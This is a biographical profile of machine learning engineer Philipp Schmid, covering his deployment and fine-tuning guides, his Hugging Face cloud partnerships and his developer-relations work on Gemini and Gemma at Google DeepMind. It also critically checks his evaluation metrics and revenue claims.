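# Philipp Schmid: from Hugging Face technical lead to Google DeepMind developer relations

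## Who is Philipp Schmid, and how did he start in machine learning?

Philipp Schmid is a German machine learning engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Developers know him mainly for his practical guides to running language models and adapting them to a particular job. The guides usually include complete code. His early guides use small models that sort text or find answers in it, while the later ones use large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. LLMs produce text in response to text and often other inputs.

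Schmid started his blog in February 2020. In June 2021 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave him its honorary title of Machine Learning Hero and described him as a machine learning and technical lead at the company Hugging Face (AWS, 2021). His GitHub profile still listed him as a technical lead there in May 2024. He said in *Google DeepMind's AI playbook for engineering at hyperspeed*, a June 2025 podcast interview, that he had joined Google DeepMind in early February that year. The conference organiser AI Engineer lists him as a Staff Engineer in 2026 (*Philipp Schmid*).

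Schmid works in developer relations at DeepMind, which means he helps outside programmers use the company's technology and passes their feedback to the company. That technology is mostly two families of models, Gemini and Gemma. Gemini models are hosted, so they run on Google's servers and programmers use them over the internet. Gemma models are open, so anyone can download their trained weights, run them on their own machine and adapt them. Schmid also gives talks on agents, which are systems where a language model chooses its own steps and uses software tools to reach a goal, and on evals, which are repeatable tests of how well and how often a model or agent does what its builders want.

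Hugging Face runs a public website where people share models, datasets and small applications. It also sells business accounts and inference, which means running a trained model to get an output. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf created the Transformers library, according to the World Economic Forum's *Thomas Wolf* biography. Transformers is a free Python package that lets programmers load a trained model in a few lines of code. Schmid used it in his 2020 language guides.

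### Before Hugging Face

In a biography he wrote while at Hugging Face, Schmid said he had designed and built cloud machine learning systems for financial technology and insurance companies. His website, his GitHub profile and Amazon's 2021 notice don't name those companies or any school or university. He wrote in the biography that he had been interested in cloud computing and machine learning for seven years, and in the GitHub profile for "7+ years", so his interest probably began around 2016 or 2017. Both pages are now out of date, and they give his current focus as LLMs for business that use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards the answers that people prefer.

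The blog is better evidence of what he could do, because readers can see the code. A dataset on Hugging Face preserves the text of his older posts. The first, dated 26 February 2020, introduces Google Colab, a free service for writing and running Python in a web browser on Google's machines. Schmid listed what users got for free: two processor cores, about 12.5 GB of memory, a graphics processor to speed up machine learning, and sessions of up to 12 hours. The rest of the post covers routine tasks such as connecting Google Drive, moving files in and out, and copying in a code repository. He doesn't train a model in the post, but he used Colab to train both of the models he published that May, so a reader with a Google account could repeat the work for free.

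### The German tweet classifier

On 22 May 2020 Schmid published a guide to building a classifier for German text. He wrote that most tutorials used English, although only about 1.2 billion of the world's 7.5 billion people were native English speakers. His guide uses BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT learns to represent each word using the words on both sides of it, and does not write replies as an LLM does. A programmer adds an output layer and then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

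Schmid chose a German-only model, a version of DistilBERT, which is itself a smaller version of BERT. He acknowledged that multilingual models such as Google's mBERT, which covers 104 languages, already did well on certain tasks, but they cost more because they are bigger and need more data and longer training. He said the German DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than a standard English BERT, ran 60% faster, and kept over 95% of the performance.

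The tweets came from GermEval 2019, a public competition in detecting offensive German. Its organisers, Struß, Siegel and colleagues, define the four classes in *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task* (2019). "Profanity" is swearing not aimed at anyone. An "insult" attributes bad qualities to a person. "Abuse" degrades someone as a member of a group, or treats a person as less than human. Inoffensive tweets are "other".

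The procedure is short:

1. Install Simple Transformers, a library that wraps Transformers so that fine-tuning takes only a few lines.
2. Download the competition's training tweets and its labelled test tweets, join them into one table, and turn each class name into a number.
3. Split the table at random, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. This gave Schmid 6,309 and 702 tweets.
4. Load the German model with four output classes and train it for four passes over the data.
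5. Score it on the 702 tweets it has not seen.
6. Pack the model's files into an archive, load them again and classify some real tweets. Schmid tried one harmless tweet and one insult, and the model labelled both correctly.

The model scored 0.6895, and Schmid reported that the highest score in the competition was 0.7361. He worked out that he would have placed in the top 20 without tuning any settings, which he called "pretty impressive."

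It is less impressive than it looks. His score is a "micro" F1, which pools the four classes before it counts errors. Suppose the model gets *c* tweets right and *e* wrong. Each wrong answer counts twice, once as a miss for the true class and once as a false alarm for the class the model picked, so

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *e* + *e*) = *c* / (*c* + *e*),

which is plain accuracy. (His printed results do show the same number for both.) And accuracy is a poor guide here, because about 68% of the tweets are "other". A program that labelled every tweet "other" would score roughly 0.68. Schmid's model got 484 of its 702 test tweets right; the lazy program would expect about 476.

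This is why Struß and colleagues ranked the entries by "macro" F1, which gives the four classes equal weight. On that measure the lazy program would score about 20 out of 100. The 0.7361 that Schmid quoted is the accuracy of the winning entry, from the University Politehnica of Bucharest, whose official score was 53.59. An entry from the University of Zurich had a higher accuracy, 74.46%. Schmid did not report a macro F1, so his claim to a top-20 place among the 28 entries lacks solid evidence.

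His random split probably helped him too. The organisers had put all of each user's tweets in the same file, so that a classifier could not benefit from learning a person's style or favourite topics. Schmid undid that precaution when he shuffled the two files together.

The model did learn something. In his results, it scored 0.25 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where a program that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. So the guide is weak as an evaluation, but it is much better as a set of instructions, because the whole pipeline runs on free hardware and a reader could swap in a French, Spanish or Russian model from the Transformers library with little extra work.

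### Fitting models into AWS Lambda

Much of Schmid's writing in 2020 is about what happens after a model is trained. "A model which does not work in production is worth nothing," he wrote in *Scaling Machine Learning from ZERO to HERO*, published on 8 May 2020, two weeks before the German guide. The article covers deployment, which means making inference available as a service, and uses AWS Lambda to do it. Lambda runs code only when a request arrives, adds capacity automatically as requests increase, and charges only for the computing time used. This suits a model that usually gets a few requests a day but occasionally gets many at once.

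A Lambda function and its libraries could take up no more than 250 MB unzipped, but a normal installation of PyTorch, the library that ran his models, took up about 470 MB.

His example was an image classifier that labels a photographed car as whole or damaged. To get under the limit, he used a smaller build of PyTorch made for ordinary processors. He then used a plug-in to delete unneeded files, leave out packages that Lambda already supplies, and keep the rest compressed until the function starts. The model still did not fit, so he stored it in S3, Amazon's file storage, and wrote the function to read it into memory on start-up. Once the function was warm, a test request took 319 milliseconds. The first request took far longer because the function first had to unpack the libraries and fetch the model.

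On 30 June he applied the same technique to language in *Serverless BERT with HuggingFace and AWS Lambda*, which the website Towards Data Science republished. A user sends the function a paragraph and a question. The model scores each word or word fragment both as a possible start of the answer and as a possible end, and the function returns the text between the best start and the best end. When Schmid gave it the abstract of the original BERT paper and asked for BERT's best score on a question-answering test, it returned the right figure, 83.1. He packaged the small configuration and vocabulary files with the function, which loaded only the large weights file from S3.

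Others had run into the same problem. Sela, of Amazon, gives the same 250 MB limit in *Pay as you go machine learning inference with AWS Lambda*, adds a 512 MB limit on temporary storage, and warns that downloading packages from S3 can raise the cost. In *Cost-effective Deployment of BERT Models in Serverless Environment*, Suppa, Benešová and Švec also found the freely available BERT models too large for Lambda. They used a large model to train a smaller one that would fit, rather than changing the packaging.

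Amazon then removed the obstacle in two steps, and Schmid wrote about both. First, Amazon let Lambda functions attach a shared network disk, the Elastic File System (EFS). His guide of 12 August, *Mount your AWS EFS volume into AWS Lambda with the Serverless Framework*, shows how to connect the disk, using a toy function as an example. Users still had to put the libraries on the disk manually, and he mentioned that he was building a tool for this, efsync.

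The tool was ready by 15 November, when Schmid rebuilt the question-answering service in *New Serverless BERT with Huggingface, AWS Lambda, and AWS EFS*. Efsync installs the Python libraries directly on the shared disk, which takes five to ten minutes. That frees nearly all of the 250 MB for the model, so the function no longer has to fetch it from S3. He had set out to fix the slow loading of the June version, with mixed results. The first request took about 29 seconds, 15 of them spent starting up the model, but the second took 390 milliseconds.

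At its re:Invent conference in December, Amazon announced that Lambda would accept container images, complete software environments packed into one file, of up to 10 GB. A single image could hold both the libraries and the model. Schmid moved his service over in *Serverless BERT with HuggingFace, AWS Lambda, and Docker*, and measured 27.8 seconds for the very first request, hardly better than in November. After more than 15 minutes idle, the function took 6.7 seconds to start, while a warm request took about 220 milliseconds. Those times are good for a service in use all day, but Lambda's pricing is most attractive for one that gets a question every hour or so, where a user would often still wait several seconds.

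Six months later, when AWS named him a Hero, it cited this work of putting language models into production with Lambda. It also called him an avid advocate of Amazon SageMaker, its cloud service for training and deploying machine learning models. By then, Amazon had a partnership with his new employer involving SageMaker.

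## What did he build at Hugging Face?

Schmid probably joined Hugging Face in early 2021. AWS already described him as a technical lead there that June, and he later wrote on his GitHub profile of four years of growth at the company before he left for DeepMind in 2025.

At first he worked mainly with Amazon. The Eventbrite listing for an early workshop, *Getting Started & Going to Production with Hugging Face and Amazon SageMaker*, describes him as the leader of the collaboration with the SageMaker team. His work later extended to other companies. He added Microsoft's Azure in his website biography, and by May 2024 he had added Google Cloud and Cloudflare on GitHub. A later biography from the AI Accelerator Institute also includes Digital Ocean and Dell. Articles he wrote or co-wrote for Hugging Face in 2024 support much of this. They cover offering open LLMs through Google's Vertex AI, running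 models on Amazon's Inferentia2 chips and training them on Nvidia's cloud.

AWS named Schmid a Machine Learning Hero partly for his teaching. Besides his Lambda work, it singled out a guide to training a summarising model across several machines on SageMaker, and mentioned his blog and meetup talks. Schmid calls himself the first German to hold the title. AWS made no such claim in its notice, although it did point out the first Heroes based in Peru and Ukraine.

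### Training and deploying on SageMaker

Before 2021, a developer who wanted to train a Hugging Face model on SageMaker usually had to build a container image first. This required choosing versions of PyTorch, Transformers and the graphics processor (GPU) software that worked together, packing them into the image, and making it work with SageMaker. Hugging Face told Tech Brew (2021) that using its latest libraries inside SageMaker was one of its customers' main requests.

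The two companies announced their partnership on 23 March 2021, in AWS's *Leverage state of the art Natural Language Processing with Hugging Face* (2021). They supplied ready-made containers and an extension to SageMaker's Python package. Hugging Face's *The Partnership* shows how to use them to train DistilBERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with 25,000 reviews for training and 10,000 for testing:

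1. Write an ordinary Transformers script that loads the reviews, trains the model, tests it and saves it.
2. Turn the reviews into the numbers the model reads, and upload them to S3.
3. Create an "estimator", a Python object that holds the name of the script, the type and number of machines, the library versions and the training settings.
4. Call the estimator's "fit" command. SageMaker starts the machine, loads the container, copies in the script and data, and runs the training. It then saves the model to S3 and shuts the machine down.

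Amazon charges by the second, so users don't pay for a machine left on overnight by mistake. They can train on spare machines at a discount, though Amazon may take these back at any time. Hugging Face therefore advises saving progress regularly. In its example, the job ran for 874 seconds and Amazon charged for 105, a saving of 88%. A developer can spread the same training over two larger machines by changing the estimator's settings, without changing the script.

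The March release covered only training. To get predictions from the finished model, a developer could upload it to Hugging Face's hosted service or write the inference code for SageMaker. In July the companies also released containers for inference, which AWS (2021) called the number one requirement of customers already using the training containers. With a few lines of code, a developer could now deploy one of more than 10,000 models on Hugging Face or a model they had trained themselves.

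This was much the same packaging problem Schmid had worked on in his 2020 posts about Lambda. The standard SageMaker service has a different drawback: it keeps a machine running, which costs money, until someone deletes it.

It is hard to tell how much of the integration Schmid wrote. AI Engineer credits him with an early guide to the partnership, and he led the technical side for Hugging Face, but Amazon named no engineers in its July notice.

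The integration also required more setup than Hugging Face's slogan, "One Command is All you Need", suggests. Until July 2026, users had to find SageMaker in Amazon's console, configure an environment, set up permissions and often request a larger GPU allowance, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now integrates with Hugging Face for one-click model deployment* (2026). Amazon then added buttons that open a Hugging Face model directly in SageMaker Studio, its web-based workspace.

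### A container for large language models

By 2023 many developers wanted to run LLMs, which are much harder to serve than DistilBERT. On 31 May, Schmid (2023) presented a new container for them in *Introducing the Hugging Face LLM Inference Container for Amazon SageMaker*. His example is a 12-billion-parameter chat model from the Open Assistant project. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 24 GB. He used a machine with four 24 GB GPUs, so the weights alone would fill one GPU and leave no memory for computation.

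The container packages Text Generation Inference (TGI), Hugging Face's open-source program for serving LLMs, with the software it needs. TGI deals with the size of the models and the number of users in several ways:

- Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers inside the model across the GPUs. Each GPU does its share of every calculation, and TGI combines the results.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits, the 12-billion-parameter model needs about 12 GB, and Schmid suggests a cheaper machine for that version. The answers of some models may get worse.
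- Continuous batching lets the GPUs work on several users' requests together. When one answer is finished, a waiting request takes its place immediately, without waiting for the longest answer in the group.
- Token streaming sends the text to the user piece by piece as the model produces it.

To deploy the model, a developer looks up the container's address with one command, then specifies the model, the number of GPUs and the maximum text length. Schmid allowed 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) for the input and 2,048 for input and answer together. According to the version of the guide on Hugging Face's website, SageMaker then takes five to ten minutes to set up the service. The guide ends with a small chat page that sends the user's questions to the model.

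Schmid and Boudier wrote Amazon's launch article, *Announcing the launch of new Hugging Face LLM Inference containers*, with five Amazon employees. Its example uses GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. They asked the model to continue a sentence about the first reptile to do something, and it produced a list that included a polecat and a skunk, which are both mammals. The container makes a model easier to run but doesn't make its answers more accurate.

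Schmid's part in explaining and launching the container is well documented, but neither article names the programmers who wrote TGI. In March 2025, AWS was still recommending TGI on SageMaker for the DeepSeek-R1 models.

### Inference Endpoints

A SageMaker user still needs an Amazon account and some knowledge of Amazon's tools. Inference Endpoints, which Hugging Face launched in September 2022, removes most of that work. A customer picks a model on Hugging Face's website, then a cloud provider, a region, a type of machine and a security level. Hugging Face then starts the machine, installs the software, gives the customer a web address for requests, and adds or removes machines as traffic changes. In VentureBeat's *Hugging Face steps toward democratizing AI and ML with latest offering*, the company said the process would take a couple of minutes, whereas data scientists typically spent one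 or two weeks on it.

Schmid's *Custom Inference with Hugging Face Inference Endpoints* explains how customers who need more than the standard behaviour can add code to a model by placing a file called handler.py beside it. One function in the file loads the model when the service starts. A second runs on every request and can change the input and output.

His example is a model that detects emotions in text. He added a check that returns "happy" on American public holidays, whatever the text. A sentence about a tough day, dated 4 July, came back as "happy" with a score of 1. The example is a joke, but a company could use the same method to apply its own rules to a model's output. Schmid says the process takes less than 30 minutes.

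Customers' accounts suggest that the service saved work. In a post that Hugging Face (2023) published, one company described moving some of its models from Amazon's container service, where it had managed them itself. A software engineer at another company, Phamily, says in Hugging Face's *Machine Learning At Your Service* that the service saved a week of a developer's time. Hugging Face chose both accounts, so we can learn little from them about customers who were less happy.

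The service has changed since 2022. By June 2026 customers could choose newer serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, as well as TGI. Prices started at $0.06 an hour, and Hugging Face charged by the minute.

### His claims about customers and revenue

Schmid calls himself the creator of Inference Endpoints on his website and on GitHub. His website also says the service grew from no customers to more than 1,000 in four months. AI Engineer says only that he "contributed to" infrastructure supporting the service. The VentureBeat article on the launch quotes Jeff Boudier, Hugging Face's product director, and doesn't mention Schmid. He may well have led the engineering, but neither AI Engineer nor VentureBeat calls him the creator.

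Nobody outside the company seems to have published a figure for those first four months. In February 2023, Boudier said that more than 1,000 customers a month were using Hugging Face's products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS bets big on open source machine learning*, but he was talking about SageMaker, a separate service. Hugging Face said in 2026 that "thousands of developers and teams" used Inference Endpoints, so 1,000 early customers is plausible.

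A speaker biography from the AI Accelerator Institute credits Schmid with "helping to increase revenue to $70 million in just 3 years" through Hugging Face's cloud and hardware products. The biography is for a June 2025 talk but still lists him at Hugging Face, which he left in February 2025. In his later GitHub profile, he says he was instrumental in taking revenue from zero to about $100 million in four years.

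Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, once agreed with the lower figure. Sacra's *Hugging Face* put annual recurring revenue, meaning a year's income at the current rate, at $70 million at the end of 2023. It has since cut that estimate in half:

| Date | Sacra's current estimate of annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | about $30 million |
| End of 2023 | $35 million |
| End of 2024 | $53 million |
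| End of 2025 | $81 million |
| June 2026 | $100 million |

The lower figures fit better with what investors paid. Victor and Efrati reported in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation* in August 2023 that the new valuation was more than 100 times annualised revenue. Sacra gives the valuation as $4.5 billion, so annualised revenue must have been below $45 million.

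On these estimates, Hugging Face passed $100 million more than a year after Schmid left. His figures could be right if they include one-off consulting work, which recurring revenue usually leaves out. In its first estimate, Sacra attributed the growth mainly to consulting contracts with Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Schmid worked on cloud partnerships with two of those companies, so he probably helped revenue grow, but the outside figures don't show by how much.

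### Teaching people to fine-tune open models

Schmid also taught developers to adapt open LLMs themselves. One of his main guides on this, *How to Fine-Tune LLMs in 2024 with Hugging Face* (Schmid, 23 January 2024), covers the whole process on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, about as much as a high-end gaming card has.

The guide first covers how to decide whether fine-tuning suits the task. The reader then sets up the software and converts the training examples to OpenAI's chat format, which labels each message by who wrote it. The reader trains the model with TRL, a Hugging Face library. The guide uses "packing", which joins short examples into longer ones so that the GPU wastes less time on blank space. After that, the reader tests the model and deploys it with TGI, the program inside the SageMaker container.

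The hard part is fitting the training into 24 GB. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take about 14 GB at two bytes each. Ordinary training also computes a correction for every weight, which takes another 14 GB, and the usual training method keeps two running averages per weight, which take about 56 GB more. The total is about 84 GB before the model processes any examples.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Suppose one part of the model is a matrix *W*, a table of numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 values. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

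new *W* = *W* + *B* × *A*

With a "rank" of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 values, so LoRA trains 131,072 values, about 0.8% of the number in *W*. Only these need corrections and running averages. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can permanently add the product of *B* and *A* to *W*, and the model runs as fast as before.

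This method is less flexible than full fine-tuning because the product of *A* and *B* can adjust *W* in at most 16 independent directions, rather than all 4,096. That is often enough for a narrow task. A higher rank allows larger changes but takes more memory, since rank 32 would train twice as many values.

Schmid's guide uses a variant called QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. The 7-billion-parameter model then takes about 3.5 GB, which leaves most of the card's memory free for training. According to Machine Learning Mastery's *The Machine Learning Practitioner's Guide to Fine-Tuning Language Models*, QLoRA can fit even a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB GPU.

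### Training on preferences

This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. The announcement of the 2024 guide on Hugging Face promised further guides to "alignment" with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another.

Each training example for DPO has a question and two answers, one of which somebody has marked as better. RLHF typically uses such pairs to train a second model that scores answers, and then trains the LLM to get high scores. DPO skips the second model and adjusts the LLM directly. It keeps a frozen copy of the original LLM for comparison and measures how much more, or less, likely each answer has become:

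loss = −log σ(β × (change for the better answer − change for the worse answer))

Each change is a difference in the logarithm of an answer's probability. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start both changes are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the better answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the worse one's by 3, the loss falls to 0.47. Training repeats this process over thousands of pairs.

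"Alignment" here means only fitting a model's answers to preferences that somebody has stated. If the people who compared the answers preferred confident mistakes, DPO would train the model to make them.

### What has changed since, and his repositories

These guides are now mostly of historical interest. Schmid replaced the 2024 one with *How to fine-tune open LLMs in 2025 with Hugging Face*. By then, he wrote, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters could outperform the older Llama 2 with 13 billion, and models could handle many tasks without fine-tuning. The new guide adds training across several GPUs and a method called Spectrum, which fully trains only the most informative layers of a model, roughly 30% of them.

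Hugging Face has gone further by automating much of the work. In its *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), the user asks Anthropic's coding agent for a fine-tuned model. The agent chooses the GPU, decides between LoRA and full fine-tuning, starts the job and monitors it.

Schmid's example code is still on GitHub. His most popular pinned repository, deep-learning-pytorch-huggingface, had about 1,400 stars (users' bookmarks) in August 2026. Others include easyllm, the material for a series of SageMaker workshops, and clipper.js, which turns web pages into plain formatted text.

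He also says he collaborated on Zephyr, SmolLM and StarCoder, three families of open models. His author page on Hugging Face lists only two papers, one from September 2021 and the technical report on Google's Gemma 3. The list may be incomplete, but it includes no paper on any of the three families.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion in September 2026, as Nusca reported in *It's official* (2026).

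## When did he move to Google DeepMind, and what is his job there?

Schmid almost certainly joined Google DeepMind in early February 2025. He gave that date himself on the Dev Interrupted podcast, which he recorded that May, about two days after Google unveiled its video generator Veo 3. He described himself then as "still super new".

Other evidence is consistent with a February 2025 start. By 12 March, Schmid was writing for Google. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025) presented the company's new open models to developers, and Schmid signed it as a Developer Relations Engineer. Löber, a colleague who works on the Gemini API, the interface through which programs send requests to Gemini models, also started in February 2025, so Google was probably hiring several people for this kind of work at once. Schmid's Hugging Face profile shows an article that he published there around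 December 2024, although some accounts put his move in that year.

The confusion comes from old biographies. The AI Accelerator Institute listed him at Hugging Face for his June 2025 talk, probably because it reused an earlier text, since another of its biographies gives 2025 as the year he joined Google DeepMind. The "about" page on Schmid's own website still listed Hugging Face as his current employer in March 2026, more than a year after he left.

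In the podcast, he talked about Google's decision to put AI first and about a developer relations team that was just starting, but he gave no reason for the move.

### The job

Schmid was reluctant to call Google DeepMind a startup, as his interviewer had, because it had a few thousand employees by 2025. It had merged with Google Brain, another Google AI group, and now handled nearly all of the company's AI work. Still, he found that it moved much faster than the rest of Google, releasing new models or features almost every week. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

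Schmid's team writes documentation and example code, builds a community of developers and answers their questions. It also collects complaints, and in the podcast he asked listeners to tell him where the documentation was weak or an example was missing.

The AI Accelerator Institute's 2025 biography describes him as "building the first AI DevRel team" at Google DeepMind (DevRel is short for developer relations). "First" is best read as the team's description of itself. Developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 100 million times before Gemma 3 came out, so other people at Google were probably doing some of this work under different titles.

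The team's members live in Australia, Japan, the United States and Europe, so they can rarely all meet at once. They mostly use chat and shared documents, which colleagues can read, search and comment on during their own working hours. Schmid said he normally had about ten tabs open in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and wrote code in an editor called Cursor. He also followed ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and open alternatives, because he thought it was a mistake to get stuck with one company's tools.

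He argues that the job matters because a company won't win if it only releases models and "nobody knows how to use them". This argument is most convincing when rival models are about equally good, since developers will then tend to choose the one they can get working first. But good documentation can't make up for a model that is late or weak. When Hassabis stepped down, Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule.

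Schmid's title varies by source. The podcast's host introduced him as a Senior AI Developer Relations Engineer in mid-2025. For 2026, AI Engineer lists him as a Staff Engineer, and so does Google Cloud in a biography for its Next conference. "Staff" usually ranks above "senior" at technology companies, so he probably got a promotion in between. The event organiser WeAreDevelopers still had the older title on its website in June 2026. That month he signed a Google announcement as "Developer Relations Engineer", with no rank.

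### How he distinguishes Gemini from Gemma

Schmid explained in the podcast that because Gemini is hosted, the people who build it can aim for the most capable model, or the cheapest to use, without worrying whether it fits on a customer's computer. In mid-2025 the main versions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, for difficult work, and the cheaper 2.5 Flash.

A different research team at Google DeepMind makes Gemma, drawing on the Gemini team's research. Gemma's models are designed to run on a single GPU, a laptop or a phone, even offline.

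Gemma 3 came in four sizes, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and all but the smallest accepted images as well as text. Schmid said the largest would run on a recent MacBook Pro, or on a medium-sized GPU that rents for about $500 a month, and that even the 12-billion version would fit on a phone. Most machines would need quantized versions to do this. The two models take up 54 GB and 24 GB at two bytes per parameter, but only 13.5 GB and 6 GB at 4 bits, which a good laptop and an expensive phone, respectively, can hold.

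The names Gemini and Gemma don't separate hosted models from open ones quite as neatly as his explanation suggests. He mentioned that a new Gemma model was becoming Gemini Nano, which runs on the user's own device. Google's *Interactions API* documentation now lists two Gemma models that Google hosts. Developers can try Gemma on Google's servers and download it later, but they can't download the Gemini models on the same list.

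Both families have since had newer releases. The current open generation is Gemma 4, which the Gemma Team describes in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Its five models have from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters and can write out their reasoning before they answer. Google released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change them freely, including in commercial products.

According to the team, the smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches the largest Gemma 3 with a tenth of the parameters (2.3 billion). That is a little generous, because the count excludes some of the model's parameters, which total about 5 billion, and the model scores lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (60.0 against 67.6). It does score higher on a set of 2026 competition mathematics problems (37.5 against 20.8).

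Gemini is also in its fourth generation. The API offers Gemini 4 Argon. On 18 November 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented another version, meant for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

### His name on the Gemma 3 report

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Schmid alphabetically among more than 100 contributors, but not among the core contributors, leads or technical leads. His Hugging Face profile confirms that this is the same Philipp Schmid.

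The team listed him as a contributor but doesn't describe each contributor's work, so the listing doesn't show what he did. He had been at Google for about five weeks when Gemma 3 came out, so he can have had little to do with most of the training, which for the largest model covered 14 trillion tokens. He more likely helped with the release. Besides co-writing the developer guide, he was working that spring on a fine-tuned model called gemma-text-to-sql, which, judging by its name, turns plain questions into database queries.

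The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not list him as a contributor. That fits a shift in his work towards agents and the Gemini API, although Google Cloud and AI Engineer still connected him with Gemma in 2026.

### From Gemini workshops to agents

His workshops show the same shift. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, he led a session on the Gemini 2.5 models that lasted an hour and three quarters. AI Engineer describes it as hands-on, with notebooks on GitHub that combine explanations with runnable code. He started with basics such as getting API access, then covered images and other media, keeping track of a conversation, and using tools. He also connected Gemini to outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data.

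Schmid keeps other examples in a public GitHub repository, gemini-samples. He also maintains mcp-cli, a small program for working with MCP from the command line.

The 2026 workshop, at AI Engineer Europe, was about agents from the start. Schmid and his colleague Thor Schaeff showed how a coding agent written in Python calls tools and keeps a record of what has happened so far. They then built voice agents that reply in real time. They also compared the older generateContent with the newer Interactions API, two ways for a program to call Gemini.

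### How the Interactions API keeps a conversation

With generateContent, the model receives only what the current request contains, so the developer's program has to store the conversation and send all of it every time. For example, if a user gives their name in one message and asks for it in the next, the model can answer only if the program sends the first message again.

Suppose each question-and-answer exchange is 500 tokens long. The twentieth request must then include the 19 earlier exchanges, or 9,500 tokens, as well as the new question. Over all twenty requests, the program sends 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 95,000 tokens of old text.

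The Interactions API can move this work to Google's servers:

1. The developer's program sends the first message. The server runs the model, stores the exchange and returns the answer with an ID.
2. The program sends the next message together with that ID, in a field named previous_interaction_id.
3. The server looks up the earlier exchange, adds the new message and runs the model on both.
4. The server returns a new ID for the program to use next time.

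The ID restores only the earlier inputs and outputs. The developer must still send the general instructions, the list of tools and settings such as the temperature (how varied the answers are) with every request. A developer who forgets could end up with an agent that has the conversation history but not its tools.

The model also still has to take in the whole history each time. Google expects costs to fall because its servers can more easily reuse processing from earlier messages (caching), but it gives no figure for the saving. Caching also works when the program sends the history itself, but less reliably.

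Storing an agent's history is harder than storing a simple chatbot's messages, because the history also includes the model's reasoning, its requests to use tools and the results. The Interactions API records each of these as a separate step, in order, so a developer can see where an agent went wrong. Google introduced the test version in December 2025. In its *Interactions API* announcement, it explained that it had designed generateContent for single requests and answers, and that forcing agents into it would have made it too complicated and fragile.

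The new API also lets developers switch between agents and models within a conversation. For example, Google's Deep Research agent can collect material and an ordinary Gemini model can then summarise it. Long jobs can run in the background while the developer's program does something else.

In return, Google stores the conversation by default, for 55 days for paying customers and one day for free users. Developers on the free tier therefore need to keep their own copy of any conversation a user might resume more than a day later. Developers who handle confidential material can turn storage off, but they then have to send the full history themselves, as with generateContent, and can't run jobs in the background.

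In December Google still recommended generateContent for ordinary commercial use. But in June 2026 Çevik and Schmid announced in *Interactions API* that the new interface was ready for general use and was now the main one, and they called generateContent "legacy". They promised to keep supporting generateContent and to bring new mainline Gemini models to it, but expected the most advanced agent features to appear increasingly on the Interactions API alone. Existing programs will therefore keep working, but developers who want those features will have to rewrite some code, and Google has published a guide to help them.

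Ali Çevik is a product manager, and he and Schmid don't say who designed or programmed the API. Schmid's documented role is explaining it, through the announcement and the workshop.

The announcement also shows a change in Schmid's job: his team once wrote its guides for people and now has to make them work for software as well. Çevik and Schmid wrote that most developers now build their applications with coding agents. Schmid had explained in the podcast that a model's information is limited to its training data, so it can write good code for an old version of a library and have no information about the new one. Google therefore offers a "skill" for the Interactions API, a package of instructions that a developer installs with one command and that gives the coding agent up-to-date examples.

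On 12 November 2026 Google launched another interface for developers, the Gemini Decisions API. GadgetBond's *Google launches Gemini Decisions API for faster AI decisions* (2026) describes it as a fast way to route requests, score material and evaluate results. A program sends text, images or other input along with questions, and a model called Gemini Decision 1 returns "calibrated answers". Calibrated normally means the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

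## What does he argue in public about models, agents and risk?

Schmid publishes his longer pieces on his blog and is also active on X and LinkedIn. He speaks at developer conferences, and AI Engineer lists four of his talks from 2025 and 2026.

His blog can reach many people. On 30 June 2025, a user posted his essay *The New Skill in AI is Not Prompting, It's Context Engineering* to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it received 915 points and 518 comments.

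According to a note on Fantasy's *Democratizing AI with Hugging Face*, an interview from Schmid's time at Hugging Face, his views are his own and not those of Hugging Face or AWS. The note doesn't cover Google, whose products feature in much of what he has written since.

### Open or hosted models

In the 2025 podcast, the host asked whether companies should use a standard hosted model or run and fine-tune their own. Schmid said it depended on the use case, and suggested working in this order:

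1. Build a prototype with a hosted model, which needs little more than an access key.
2. Decide how accurate the system must be to be worth having. His example was at least 80%.
3. Ask whether anything rules a hosted model out. The provider's service might go down for an hour, or the company might have to know where its data is processed.
4. Compare the full costs, and fine-tune an open model if the gain justifies the work.

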